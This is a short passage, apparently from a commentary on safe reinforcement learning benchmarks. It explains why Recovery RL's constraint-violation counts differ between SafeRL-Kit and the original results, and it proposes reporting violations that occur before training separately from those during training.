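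Recovery RL's violation record looked much worse on SafeRL-Kit's pole-balancing task than in its original results. SafeRL-Kit counted the steps Recovery RL used to learn to predict danger as part of training. The tasks also differ, so this difference in counting may explain only part of the gap.

I think every real violation should count, but those that happen before training should go in a separate column from those during training. Readers can then divide the earlier violations by the number of runs that will share the data. Simulated violations can stay out of the total, but the simulator should be listed under prior knowledge because the agent's safety depends on its accuracy. Thananjeyan and colleagues already report the number of violations in each of their main datasets, which takes one sentence per task.
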